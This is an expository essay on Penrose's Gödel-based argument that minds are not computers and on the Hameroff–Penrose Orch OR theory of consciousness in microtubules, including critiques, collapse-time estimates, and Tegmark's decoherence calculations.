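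It can be hard to tell whether even a short list of axioms is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, takes Peano arithmetic and adds the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain program never stops, so the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. Someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could also tell whether any given program ever stops, which no computer can do. An argument that starts by crediting mathematicians with this ability assumes what Lucas and Penrose want to prove.

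Feferman was a more sympathetic critic. He found it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, and he pointed out that no mathematician works by running through all possible proofs until they find the right one. But he did not think Gödel's theorem strengthened the case. Penrose assumes that mathematicians recognise a system as sound by grasping the objects it describes. Feferman doubted that set theory describes a definite realm of objects. Logicians can also gain confidence in a system by showing that it is consistent if some more trustworthy system is. This gives them good reason to rely on particular systems, but no guarantee about everything that people could ever prove.

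### A machine that cannot know which machine it is

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in 1951. Let K be everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove, and assume all of it is true. If K consists of exactly the theorems of some system F, then F is consistent, and its sentence G is true but outside K. The negation of G is false, so it is outside K too. So either no machine can match the idealised mathematician, or there are mathematical truths that no human could prove. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he had proved it.

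Koellner set out to discover whether anyone could. He wrote down rules for K that are very generous to Penrose. The idealised mathematician knows every truth of logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. She draws every valid inference and proves only truths, and whenever she can prove something she can also prove that she can. Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these rules together with the standard principles of arithmetic and truth. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had worked out what else is compatible with them:

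| Claim | Compatible with the rules? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what she can prove | Yes |
| She knows that some machine does | Yes |
| There is a particular machine of which she knows this | No |

So she could be a machine, and even know that she is one, as long as she does not know which machine she is. This objection defeats the 1989 argument unless its defenders add another premise, and it is hard to see what that premise would be.

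Penrose accepts that such an unknowable program is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle questions that go beyond standard set theory, even though it evolved to help our remote ancestors survive, and they never faced such questions. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which later proved useful for mathematics. But those who think the mind is a computer can say the same about a general capacity for learning and reasoning, so the point supports neither side.

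He also considers robots that learn mathematics through artificial neural networks or simulated evolution. The finished robot might be too complicated for anyone to understand, but its builders would know the procedures that produced it. Penrose argues that one could in principle work out from these procedures the whole system of statements that such robots would regard as proved. That may be so, but someone could know how the system came about without knowing that it is consistent.

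Other critics appeal to human error. If mathematicians sometimes believe false things, a program that matches them may be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent programs. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued this in a review, McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, and cited Alfred Kempe's faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map. (The star is Penrose's symbol for an unassailable belief.) Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that succeeded in 1976. His claim is about the standard by which they recognise mistakes. If that standard were unsound, he says, the whole of science would fail too. This is a fair reply to critics who rely only on such errors, but Chalmers is not one of them. However, scientists can trust the mathematics they use without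 being certain that every method of proof people might ever accept is sound.

### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose's book of 1994, contains a new argument that does not require the mathematician to examine F. She merely supposes that F captures all her methods of proof, or "I am F" for short, and reasons from there:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. The system F′, which is F with the added axiom "I am F", is then sound too.
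3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, which is exactly the kind of thing F′ should be able to do.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other system.

Chalmers considered this argument much better than the earlier one and complained that most reviewers had missed it. In Chalmers's version, the mathematician supposes that she knows she is F, so the argument could show at most that she can never discover which system she is. Penrose replied that she need only suppose that she is F, whether or not she knows it. If the argument is then valid, it shows that she cannot be any such system.

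For Chalmers the trouble lies in the second step, where she takes it as certain that her own methods are sound. Adapting a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he derived a contradiction from that certainty alone. By Gödel's method one can construct a sentence H such that

H is true if and only if she does not believe H

Suppose she believes H. She is aware of her beliefs, so she also believes that she believes H. But from H she can infer that she does not believe it, so her beliefs are inconsistent. She can follow this reasoning herself and conclude that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe H, which makes H true. If she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she will come to believe H, and her beliefs will be inconsistent. This argument does not assume that she is a machine. An immaterial soul equally certain of its own consistency would have the same problem, so Penrose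 cannot blame the contradiction on the supposition that she is F.

Penrose replies by restricting what she may assert. He imagines a being that only declares whether statements of the type "this program never stops" are true or false, and is always correct. The being can be privately convinced that it is always right without contradicting itself, because H is about belief rather than about a program, so the being never has to assert it. Penrose compares this with set theory, where one can safely reason about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets.

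The restriction works for this imaginary being, but it is less clear that it rescues the argument. To reach the Gödel sentence of F′, the mathematician still has to reason about her own soundness, even if she never asserts it. Logicians have had trouble writing this reasoning out in full. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that it seems to need a notion of truth that applies to all statements, including those about truth itself, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on that notion either break the argument or bring in assumptions that Penrose's opponents can reject. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, used a theory of truth that avoids the paradoxes. In that theory the argument is invalid, and nobody can prove or refute either half of Gödel's conclusion.

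Two later papers were slightly more favourable to Penrose. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* describes a theory in which his general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature its author calls pathological. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021) defends the two steps that Koellner had rejected. Even then, the conclusion is only that a system matching humans in arithmetic would miss some truth outside arithmetic that people know, so a machine could still prove every theorem about numbers that a human can.

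### Machines and the Riemann hypothesis

Penrose applied this argument to artificial intelligence. In 1996 he wrote that if a computer lacked genuine understanding, careful enough questioning would usually reveal it in the end. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue with a robot that is better at mathematics than any human, though Penrose did not believe a computer could really talk so fluently and intelligently. He also mentioned a set of chess problems, some designed to be easy for people and hard for computers and others the reverse, that distinguished people from computers almost perfectly. Feferman, despite his criticisms, agreed that machines cannot share the understanding that goes into finding a proof.

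On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and no ordinary paper. A day later, after several independently written programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

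This is strong evidence against the prediction. Alpöge and Claude worked together, but a machine that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis does not lack mathematical insight in any sense that shows in its results. Penrose's case for new physics requires understanding to affect what mathematicians can prove, so he cannot defend it by saying that Claude lacks a kind of understanding that has no effect on the results.

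The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the formal argument neither stronger nor weaker. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it lies inside one fixed formal system. Gödel's theorems set no limit on how difficult a theorem such a system can prove. They imply that Lean, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, however many famous problems are solved with it. Koellner's point was about all formal systems, and the consistency of many is still unknown, although mathematicians now know that his example, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added, is consistent.

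### From logic to collapse

Suppose that Penrose is right about understanding. He still needs several more steps to reach quantum physics:

1. Mathematicians' understanding affects what they say and write, so no computer could fully simulate the physical activity of their brains.
2. A computer can simulate the known laws of physics as accurately as one likes, using random numbers for the results of quantum measurements.
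3. So brains make use of some law that physicists have not yet found.
4. The likeliest place for it is collapse, because the standard equations do not explain when or how collapse happens.

In *Between The Motion And The Act*, Maudlin (1995) leaves Gödel aside and attacks the step from claims about mathematicians to claims about physics. As Penrose reports the objection, a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program could print all of it. Penrose replies that astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets, and nobody concludes that they can't learn about gravity. A program that stored answers to every possible question would also have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitates, and somebody who understood the questions would have to supply the answers.

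Penrose is right that a list of stored answers would be a poor theory of the brain. But he lacks the kind of evidence an astronomer has, because nobody has seen a mathematician do anything that requires a law beyond computation. Feferman notes that most everyday mathematics fits into fairly weak formal systems, and that the mathematics used in science seems to need nothing essentially stronger than Peano arithmetic. The argument from Gödel is about an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and makes no errors, whereas physics has to account for real mathematicians. Penrose sees this gap and asks how a computer could strive for an ideal that is beyond computation. A computer can approach such an ideal step by step, for instance by adding one consistency axiom after another.

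He also doesn't expect a direct test. He points out that no experiment can show by itself that the world is deterministic. Physicists call Newton's mechanics deterministic because its equations are, and they test the equations in other ways. Similarly, physicists would first have to find a theory of collapse and confirm it, and then prove mathematically that no computer can calculate its results.

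Penrose proposes that gravity makes superpositions unstable. He places the non-computable part in which alternative survives a collapse, not in when the collapse happens. A purely random choice would not help his argument, because a computer can imitate it with random numbers. The choices would have to be connected with the truth of what the mathematician is thinking about, and Penrose has no law that would connect them. The physicist Lajos Diósi has a very similar theory in which collapse is entirely random. Penrose sees no conflict between that theory and his own idea, and he calls his reasons for expecting a non-computable theory "admittedly far from conclusive".

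Penrose's argument also rules out much more than computers. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an extra device, called an oracle, that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which no computer can do. Penrose acknowledges that Gödel's reasoning applies to this machine too, and to a series of more powerful ones, so a brain that obeyed laws of that kind would not have genuine understanding either. He concludes that the missing theory must be something stranger. It seems more likely that the argument fails where Chalmers said it does, because certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction for any kind of mind.

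The idea that gravity causes collapse does not depend on the argument from Gödel. Penrose has other reasons for it, which come from the conflict between quantum theory and general relativity, and physicists can test it whether or not they accept that argument. To connect it with thinking, though, he needed a structure in the brain where superpositions could last long enough for gravity to end them and where the outcome could affect the signals between neurons, and he and Hameroff chose microtubules.

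## How is consciousness supposed to arise in microtubules?

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, combines Penrose's proposed law for when gravity makes a quantum state collapse with Hameroff's separate idea that microtubules process information inside neurons. Hameroff recalls in *Orch OR* that someone asked him how computing in microtubules would explain consciousness. He had no answer, and the same person advised him to read Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*. Hameroff and Penrose published the joint theory in the mid-1990s and have revised it considerably since. In every version, a very large number of microtubule proteins enter a superposition, gravity ends it, and the collapse is a moment of experience.

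### Why gravity might end a superposition

In general relativity, mass curves spacetime. A ball in one place therefore produces a slightly different spacetime from the same ball in another place, and if the ball is in a superposition of the two places, so is spacetime. Penrose thinks this causes trouble for the Schrödinger equation, which assumes a single time. Clocks run at slightly different rates in the two spacetimes, and there is no exact way to match the moments of one with the moments of the other. He treats the mismatch as an uncertainty E_G in the energy of the superposition. An unstable atomic nucleus whose energy is uncertain by an amount E lasts for about ħ/E on average, and Penrose expects the superposition to behave in the same way:

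τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is an average lifetime. As in radioactive decay, any particular collapse may come earlier or later.

E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities of matter in the two alternatives and G is Newton's constant, then

E_G = (G/2) ∬ [ρ₁(x) − ρ₂(x)] [ρ₁(y) − ρ₂(y)] / |x − y| d³x d³y

For a solid object in two positions, this is the energy it would take to pull two overlapping copies of the object that far apart against their mutual gravity. An isolated electron has so little mass that it could stay in superposition for thousands of years or far longer. A 10-kilogram cat in two separate places would collapse almost at once. (Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, their main review of the theory, put the cat's lifetime below 10⁻⁴³ seconds, but their formula gives about 10⁻²⁷.)

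The argument makes the law plausible but doesn't prove it. Most physicists who work on quantum gravity keep the Schrödinger equation and hope that a future theory will describe superposed spacetimes without collapse.

Hameroff and Penrose often take 25 milliseconds as the length of a conscious moment, because brain waves in the gamma range repeat about 40 times a second and they regard these waves as the best measurable sign of consciousness. The law then requires

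E_G ≈ ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s)/(0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J

This is about a trillion times less than the typical energy of random molecular motion at body temperature. (The review at one point gives 10⁻²⁹ joules for the same event, which would mean a lifetime of only ten microseconds.) The physicist Jack Tuszyński and colleagues asked how so little energy could influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts, while ordinary chemical forces act on the protein. That answer is consistent, but it requires something else to protect the superposition from molecular motion until gravity ends it.

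### Tubulin and microtubules

A microtubule is a hollow tube 25 nanometres wide. Its wall usually consists of 13 columns of tubulins, peanut-shaped proteins with two halves called alpha and beta. Microtubules hold cells in shape and pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. They also serve as tracks for motor proteins, which carry supplies to the synapses. Neurons do not divide, so their microtubules can last much longer than those of other cells. Each neuron contains about a billion tubulins.

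In an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, microtubules run in long parallel lines that all point the same way. In the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, the microtubules are shorter and point in both directions, and other proteins connect them into networks. Hameroff and Penrose place consciousness in these networks, where a neuron combines its inputs before it fires or stays silent.

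Hameroff had suggested in the 1980s that each tubulin could act as a bit, with two states that depend on the states of its neighbours. If a neuron's billion tubulins each switched ten million times a second, the neuron would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is a common estimate for all the synapses in the brain combined. But this comparison counts every switch as a useful operation, and nobody has shown that tubulins in a living cell compute anything.

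### Counting the tubulins

To find how many tubulins a 25-millisecond event needs, Hameroff and Penrose have to say how far their mass moves. They suppose that electrons in a tubulin shift by about a nanometre and that this drags nearby carbon nuclei by 2.5 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre), roughly the size of the nucleus itself. For one carbon nucleus with mass m and radius a, they estimate

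E_c = Gm²/a = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹)(2.0 × 10⁻²⁶)²/(2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ J

Dividing 4 × 10⁻³³ by this gives 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has about the mass of 9,000 carbon atoms, so the event needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for such a rough estimate. They assume that only one tubulin in a thousand takes part, so the event involves 20,000 neurons. This is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that several neuroscientists have proposed for a group of neurons that act together.

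The energies of the separate nuclei simply add up, so an event that is half as long needs twice as many tubulins. Starting from the figure of 2 × 10¹⁰, the requirements are:

| Time to collapse | Tubulins needed | Neurons, if one tubulin in 1,000 takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 40,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ (half the brain) |

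Hameroff and Penrose suggest that larger and faster events are also more intense. They mention Tibetan monks whose gamma waves reached 80 cycles a second during meditation, which corresponds to the third row.

All these numbers assume that each nucleus is a tiny ball with a sharp edge. But a nucleus in a molecule has no exact position. Its quantum state spreads it over a region that is typically a few thousandths of a nanometre across, and Penrose's recipe uses the average mass distribution in each alternative. If the mass fills a ball of radius r and moves by a much smaller distance d, the energy is

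Gm²d²/(2r³)

With r at 2,000 times the radius of the nucleus and d at 2.5 femtometres, this is about 16 billion times smaller than E_c. A 25-millisecond event would then need about 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, but at a billion per neuron the whole brain has only about 10²⁰. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge "a large uncertainty" about how smeared out the nuclei are. They considered displacements of the whole smoothed-out protein, of its nuclei, and of the protons and neutrons inside them, and judged that the nuclei would matter most. They don't explain why the nuclei should be sharp enough for their figure to hold. This difficulty seems to deserve more attention than it has had, because the theory's fit with groups of 20,000 neurons depends on that figure.

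### What orchestration adds

Collapses of this kind would happen all the time in stones, air and water. Hameroff and Penrose hold that each one comes with a flicker of "proto-conscious" experience that has no content or meaning. This brings them close to panpsychism, except that they attribute the simplest experience to events and not to particles. *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules* (1996) introduced the word "orchestrated" for collapses that microtubules tune themselves. In the 2014 version, a conscious event goes roughly like this:

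1. Signals arriving at the synapses set the states of tubulins in the dendrites and cell body.
2. Many tubulins enter a joint superposition, isolated from their surroundings, and process information as a quantum computer does.
3. The superposition grows until it reaches the limit set by τ ≈ ħ/E_G.
4. It collapses to one pattern of tubulin states, and this collapse is the conscious moment.
5. The pattern affects whether the neurons fire and how their synapses change. New signals then arrive and the cycle starts again.

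A person looking at a drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces would first have both perceptions in superposition, without being conscious of either. The collapse would leave only one, and she would see, for example, a vase.

Isolation matters in the second step because any air, water or stray ions that join the superposition add their mass to E_G and bring the collapse forward. They also make the result random, which would hide the non-computable influence that Penrose inferred from Gödel's theorem.

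The idea of orchestration lacks the precision of the collapse law. A crystal and a set of microtubules with the same E_G should collapse after the same average time. Hameroff and Penrose say that only the microtubules would be conscious, because these are organised and carry information about the world. But they don't say how to measure organisation or how much of it consciousness requires. Gassab and colleagues also find a large gap between events in microtubules and anything like perception or self-awareness.

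Hameroff and Penrose often cite some evidence for the fifth step. In the standard model, a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a fixed threshold. Björn Naundorf and colleagues found that in the brains of living animals the threshold varies considerably from one firing to the next. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules cause the variation. They might, but so might the ion channels in the cell's membrane, whose readiness to open depends on the cell's recent activity. A second route is less speculative, since microtubules certainly carry supplies to synapses and so help determine how strong the synapses become. But this takes far longer than 25 milliseconds and doesn't need quantum states.

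### How anaesthetics would work

Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness but leave much of the brain's activity intact, so a theory of consciousness should explain how they work. Hameroff, an anaesthetist, thinks they act on tubulin. Each tubulin contains 32 flat rings of atoms in which electrons can move freely. Most of the rings lie in oily pockets that keep out water, and anaesthetic molecules also fit into these pockets. London forces hold them there. These are weak attractions that arise when a brief imbalance of charge in one molecule produces an opposite imbalance in its neighbour. According to Orch OR, the rings' imbalances of charge, or dipoles, are normally coordinated along paths that wind around the microtubule. An anaesthetic molecule in the pocket would disturb this coordination and so prevent the superposition.

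Most researchers think anaesthetics work mainly on proteins in the membranes of neurons. Hameroff and Penrose cite an experiment by Daniel Emerson and colleagues, who anaesthetised tadpoles with a fluorescent substance called anthracene and found that it acted through microtubules in the brain. The experimenters concluded that anthracene made the microtubules less stable. That supports a role for microtubules in this kind of anaesthesia, but unstable microtubules disrupt a cell even if no quantum states are lost.

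Colchicine, a gout drug that prevents microtubules from assembling, raises the same issue. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected in 1995 that patients who take it remain conscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that Grush and Churchland had misunderstood the evidence. In their review they explain that colchicine does not get from the blood into the brain, and that neurons do not keep taking their microtubules apart and rebuilding them. When experimenters put colchicine directly into the brains of animals, it caused severe mental impairment. This refutes the objection, but the impairment is not evidence for Orch OR, because any drug that disrupts a neuron's transport system should impair thinking.

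### From changing shapes to dipoles and spins

In the original theory, a tubulin protein could switch between two shapes. In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, Hameroff and Penrose proposed that these shapes were coupled to quantum events inside the protein. A change of shape moves a lot of mass, which suits a theory based on gravity, and researchers can look for the change in a laboratory.

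Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues in Australia examined this version in 2009. They found that the known change of shape in tubulin is an irreversible chemical reaction, in which the fuel molecule GTP loses a phosphate group. A quantum bit, or qubit, needs two states that a system can pass between without leaving a trace, so this reaction cannot act as one. Driving the reaction back and forth in step throughout the brain would also take too much energy and release too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose accepted the point about energy. They now say that tubulin need not change shape noticeably, and that their early descriptions were "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading".

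The Australian group also attacked the mechanism meant to keep the tubulins in step. In 1968 the physicist Herbert Fröhlich predicted that molecules with a steady supply of energy could settle into one shared vibration, somewhat as very cold atoms form a condensate. *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013) summarises the group's finding that such a condensate would be extremely incoherent, meaning its parts would not keep the fixed quantum relation that a superposition requires. The group also found that even the condensate's ordinary, non-quantum effects would appear at room temperature only if some components were hotter than 500 kelvin, about 230 °C.

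Hameroff and Penrose reply that this calculation treated a microtubule as a single line of tubulins. Alexei Samsonovich and colleagues had simulated a two-dimensional sheet, where the vibrations were strongest in patterns that matched where other proteins attach to real microtubules. This match does not show that the condensate would be coherent, because classical vibrations also have strong and weak spots. Hameroff and Penrose rely more on electrical resonances that Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan reported in single microtubules.

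After giving up changes of shape, Hameroff and Penrose first replaced them as the qubit with the electric dipole associated with London forces. The Australian group pointed out that electrons in a single benzene-like ring are spread around the ring, so they have no two positions to switch between. The reply was that London forces always involve at least two rings, and that Orch OR uses long chains of them. In 2013 Reimers and colleagues made a deeper objection. London dipoles are fluctuations that continually appear and vanish, but a qubit needs definite states. They asked for a precise description of the qubit's states, a mechanism that entangles them, and a way to keep them coherent long enough. For processes that involve moving electrons, observed coherence lasts between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds, and even the longer time is about a billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

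Hameroff and Penrose do describe their qubit in outline. It is a superposition of two arrangements, one with all the dipoles along a winding path pointing up and the other with them all pointing down. But they have not calculated what would hold the dipoles in either arrangement, how much energy it would take to reverse them, or how paths would become entangled. They answered their critics in *Physics of Life Reviews* with *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014), whose subtitle states that the theory "is scientifically justified". The critics' demand was still reasonable, because one can't estimate the qubit's lifetime or design a decisive experiment without knowing what the states are.

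In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose prefer another candidate, the spin of electrons, and also mention the spins of atomic nuclei. Spins interact weakly with their surroundings, so they can stay in superposition much longer than charges can. But reversing a spin moves hardly any mass, so a superposition of spin up and spin down has almost no E_G, and under Penrose's law it would practically never collapse by itself. Hameroff and Penrose say only that the effect of spins on the position of nuclei is "less clear" than that of electric dipoles. This conflict affects the whole theory, because moving more mass makes gravity collapse a superposition sooner but also makes the superposition easier for the surroundings to disturb.

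In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023), Chalmers's co-author Kelvin McQueen describes Orch OR as a work in progress that comes in variants. McQueen was discussing which form of the collapse law an experiment had tested, but the description fits the biology at least as well. Although it is normal to revise a young theory, these revisions changed the physical thing whose superposition is supposed to be conscious, and the version with moving shapes was the most definite.

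### Beats

The original theory also had trouble matching the rhythm of gamma waves. If collapses occur at random with an average wait of 25 milliseconds, about one in five will come within 5 milliseconds and one in seven will take more than 50. Gamma waves are much more regular than that. The theory also needed superpositions to last 25 milliseconds in warm tissue, but the physicist Max Tegmark had calculated that they would decohere far faster.

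In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose offered a way around both problems, based on the slow throbbing that one hears when two musical notes are almost the same. Suppose a superposition contains two states with slightly different energies E₁ and E₂. Each oscillates at its own rate, and for equal amounts of the two the sum is

e^(ia) + e^(ib) = 2 e^(i(a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2), where a = −E₁t/ħ and b = −E₂t/ħ

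The first factor on the right oscillates very fast. The cosine changes slowly, and its square, which determines the probabilities, repeats |E₁ − E₂|/h times a second. If the two frequencies are 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, this beat frequency is 40 cycles a second. Hameroff and Penrose propose that gravity turns the superposition into an ordinary oscillation at the beat frequency, instead of selecting one of two positions. The oscillation would start at a random point in its cycle, but its rhythm would be regular. The superposition would have to survive only until collapse, which could happen after 10⁻⁸ seconds.

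The shorter time requires 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, as the last row of the table shows. Hameroff and Penrose say that about a billion neurons would be involved, or one per cent of the brain. One tubulin in 20 in those neurons would then have to take part, rather than one in 1,000 as before. The two frequencies must also match to within four parts in a million. If one of them drifted by one part in a million, the beat would change from 40 to 30 or 50 cycles a second. Nothing in the theory explains why the difference should be 40.

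It is also no longer clear what a conscious moment is. In the old version, it was one collapse. In the new version, about 2.5 million collapses could fit into one beat, and the review suggests in one place that the moments are the collapses and in another that they are the beats. Hameroff and Penrose call the proposal tentative and admit they have not worked out how the collapse law applies to warm systems in general.

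### Lattices and gap junctions

Orch OR also makes a claim about which of two patterns tubulins form in the brain. In the A-lattice, the alpha half of each tubulin sits beside the beta half of its neighbour all the way round the tube. In the B-lattice, alpha sits beside alpha and beta beside beta, except along a seam where the pattern breaks. Hameroff and Penrose predicted that dendrites in the cortex contain mostly the A-lattice, because its unbroken winding paths seemed best for quantum computing. Studies of mouse brains found mostly the B-lattice.

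They reply that these microtubules have several seams, so that about a third of the structure has the A pattern, and that Bandyopadhyay has preliminary evidence that microtubules can switch between the two patterns. They add that even rare, short-lived A-lattices may be enough. Rare patches might be enough for the dipole paths, but they make it harder to reach the required number of tubulins. On present evidence, the original prediction that A-lattices are common was wrong.

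A single conscious moment must also include microtubules in thousands of neurons, and most neurons are separate cells. Hameroff and Penrose appeal to gap junctions, small channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. They propose that the superposition spreads through open channels by entanglement and quantum tunnelling, and that the connected region moves around the brain as different channels open and close. Gap junctions do help neurons produce gamma waves together, but electric current through the channels explains this without entanglement. The channels also let ions through, and moving ions are the kind of disturbance that the superposition needs protection from.

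When Hameroff and Penrose reviewed their predictions in 2014, they listed tunnelling across gap junctions as untested. They had also expected gap junctions between neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells, but reported that nobody had found any. As a fallback, they suggest that microtubules in different neurons might become entangled without gap junctions, and they cite more preliminary work from Bandyopadhyay's group.

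## Can quantum states last long enough in a warm brain?

In the standard version of Orch OR, superpositions in microtubules must survive for about 25 milliseconds before gravity ends them. Many physicists doubt that they could last that long in warm, wet tissue full of moving ions. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times shorter than the theory requires.

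### How surroundings destroy interference

Suppose an ion is in a superposition of two places a distance Δx apart, and other particles keep bouncing off it. Each collision leaves a trace of where the ion was, and over a time t the collisions multiply the interference by

f(t) = exp[−Λt (1 − e^(−Δx²/2λ²))]

Λ is the number of collisions per second, and λ is the quantum wavelength of the colliding particle. If Δx is much larger than λ, a single collision is enough to end the interference. If Δx is much smaller than λ, each collision reduces the interference by a fraction of only about Δx²/2λ².

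A water molecule at body temperature has a wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, so one collision easily distinguishes positions 10 nanometres apart. Heat radiation has a wavelength of around 10,000 nanometres and barely distinguishes them. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) estimates that heat radiation alone would need about 10⁶ seconds, or 12 days, to decohere a tubulin protein in a superposition of two positions 8 nanometres apart. The threat to quantum states in a warm brain therefore comes from molecules and ions.

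Decoherence is also much faster than friction. A water molecule that hits a tiny grain takes away very little of the grain's momentum, but the molecule's path afterwards can show almost exactly where the grain was. Tegmark suspects that people who think parts of the brain are well isolated have overlooked this difference. An excitation could travel along a microtubule, losing hardly any energy, and still decohere almost at once.

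### A neuron that both fires and rests

Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow into its axon through the membrane. Their number is

N = πdLf ε₀ΔU/(qh)

Here d and L are the axon's diameter and length, f is the fraction of its surface without insulation, ΔU is the change in voltage, h is the thickness of the membrane, q is the charge of an ion and ε₀ is the electric constant. Tegmark used a diameter of 10 micrometres, a length of 10 centimetres, an uninsulated fraction of 0.001, a voltage change of 0.1 volts and a membrane thickness of 8 nanometres. These values give about two million ions, which he rounded to 10⁶. In the superposition, each ion is both inside and outside the membrane.

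By his rough estimate, an ion collides with another ion about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A collision with any of the million ions would end the superposition, so it would last about a millionth of that time, or 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Collisions with water molecules would end it just as quickly, and electric forces from nearby ions would end it in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A neuron takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire.

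### An excitation in a microtubule

Tegmark's second case was a kink, a point along a microtubule where the tubulins' electric dipoles switch direction. He estimated the charge around the kink at about 1,000 elementary charges, mostly from calcium ions bound to the tube. Some researchers think the water around microtubules is ordered and part of the quantum system, so he ignored collisions with water and counted only the electric force between the kink and one nearby ion.

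If the kink is in two places at once, the ion feels two slightly different forces and starts to move in two different ways. The interference disappears once these motions are distinguishable, after about

τ ≈ a³√(mkT)/(N g q² s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of charges, g is the constant in Coulomb's law and s is the separation of the two alternatives. Tegmark set both a and s to the width of the tube, 24 nanometres:

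τ ≈ (2.4 × 10⁻⁸)² (1.3 × 10⁻²³) / [(10³)(2.3 × 10⁻²⁸)] ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ s

He quoted this as 10⁻¹³ seconds and considered the estimate cautious, because about a thousand other ions are only slightly farther away. The kink would take about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, which is far longer, so it too behaves classically.

### The reply from Orch OR's defenders

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed that a superposition of firing and resting is unlikely, and added that it plays no role in Orch OR. But they objected that nobody had proposed superposed kinks either. In Orch OR as it then stood, each tubulin was in a superposition of two shapes. They adapted Tegmark's formula to this case:

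| Input | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of the alternatives | 24 nanometres | A few femtometres, the size of a nucleus |
| Source of the electric force | 1,000 elementary charges | The dipole of one tubulin |
| Distance to the nearest ion | 24 nanometres | 14 nanometres |
| Weakening of the force by the medium | None | Tenfold |
| Decoherence time | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

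The new times are still 250 to 2,500 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds required for Orch OR's standard conscious event. Gassab and colleagues consider them long enough to influence neurons. These times would also be more than long enough for the theory's later version, which is based on beats and in which collapse can happen after 10⁻⁸ seconds.

Most of the gain comes from the smaller separation, which lengthens the time by a factor of about ten million. Penrose's collapse law needs nuclei to move only a few femtometres, but Hameroff and Penrose suppose that electrons move about a nanometre and drag the nuclei along. Nearby ions respond to the electrons too. For one electron moving one nanometre, Tegmark's formula gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ seconds, even with the reply's distance and tenfold weakening.

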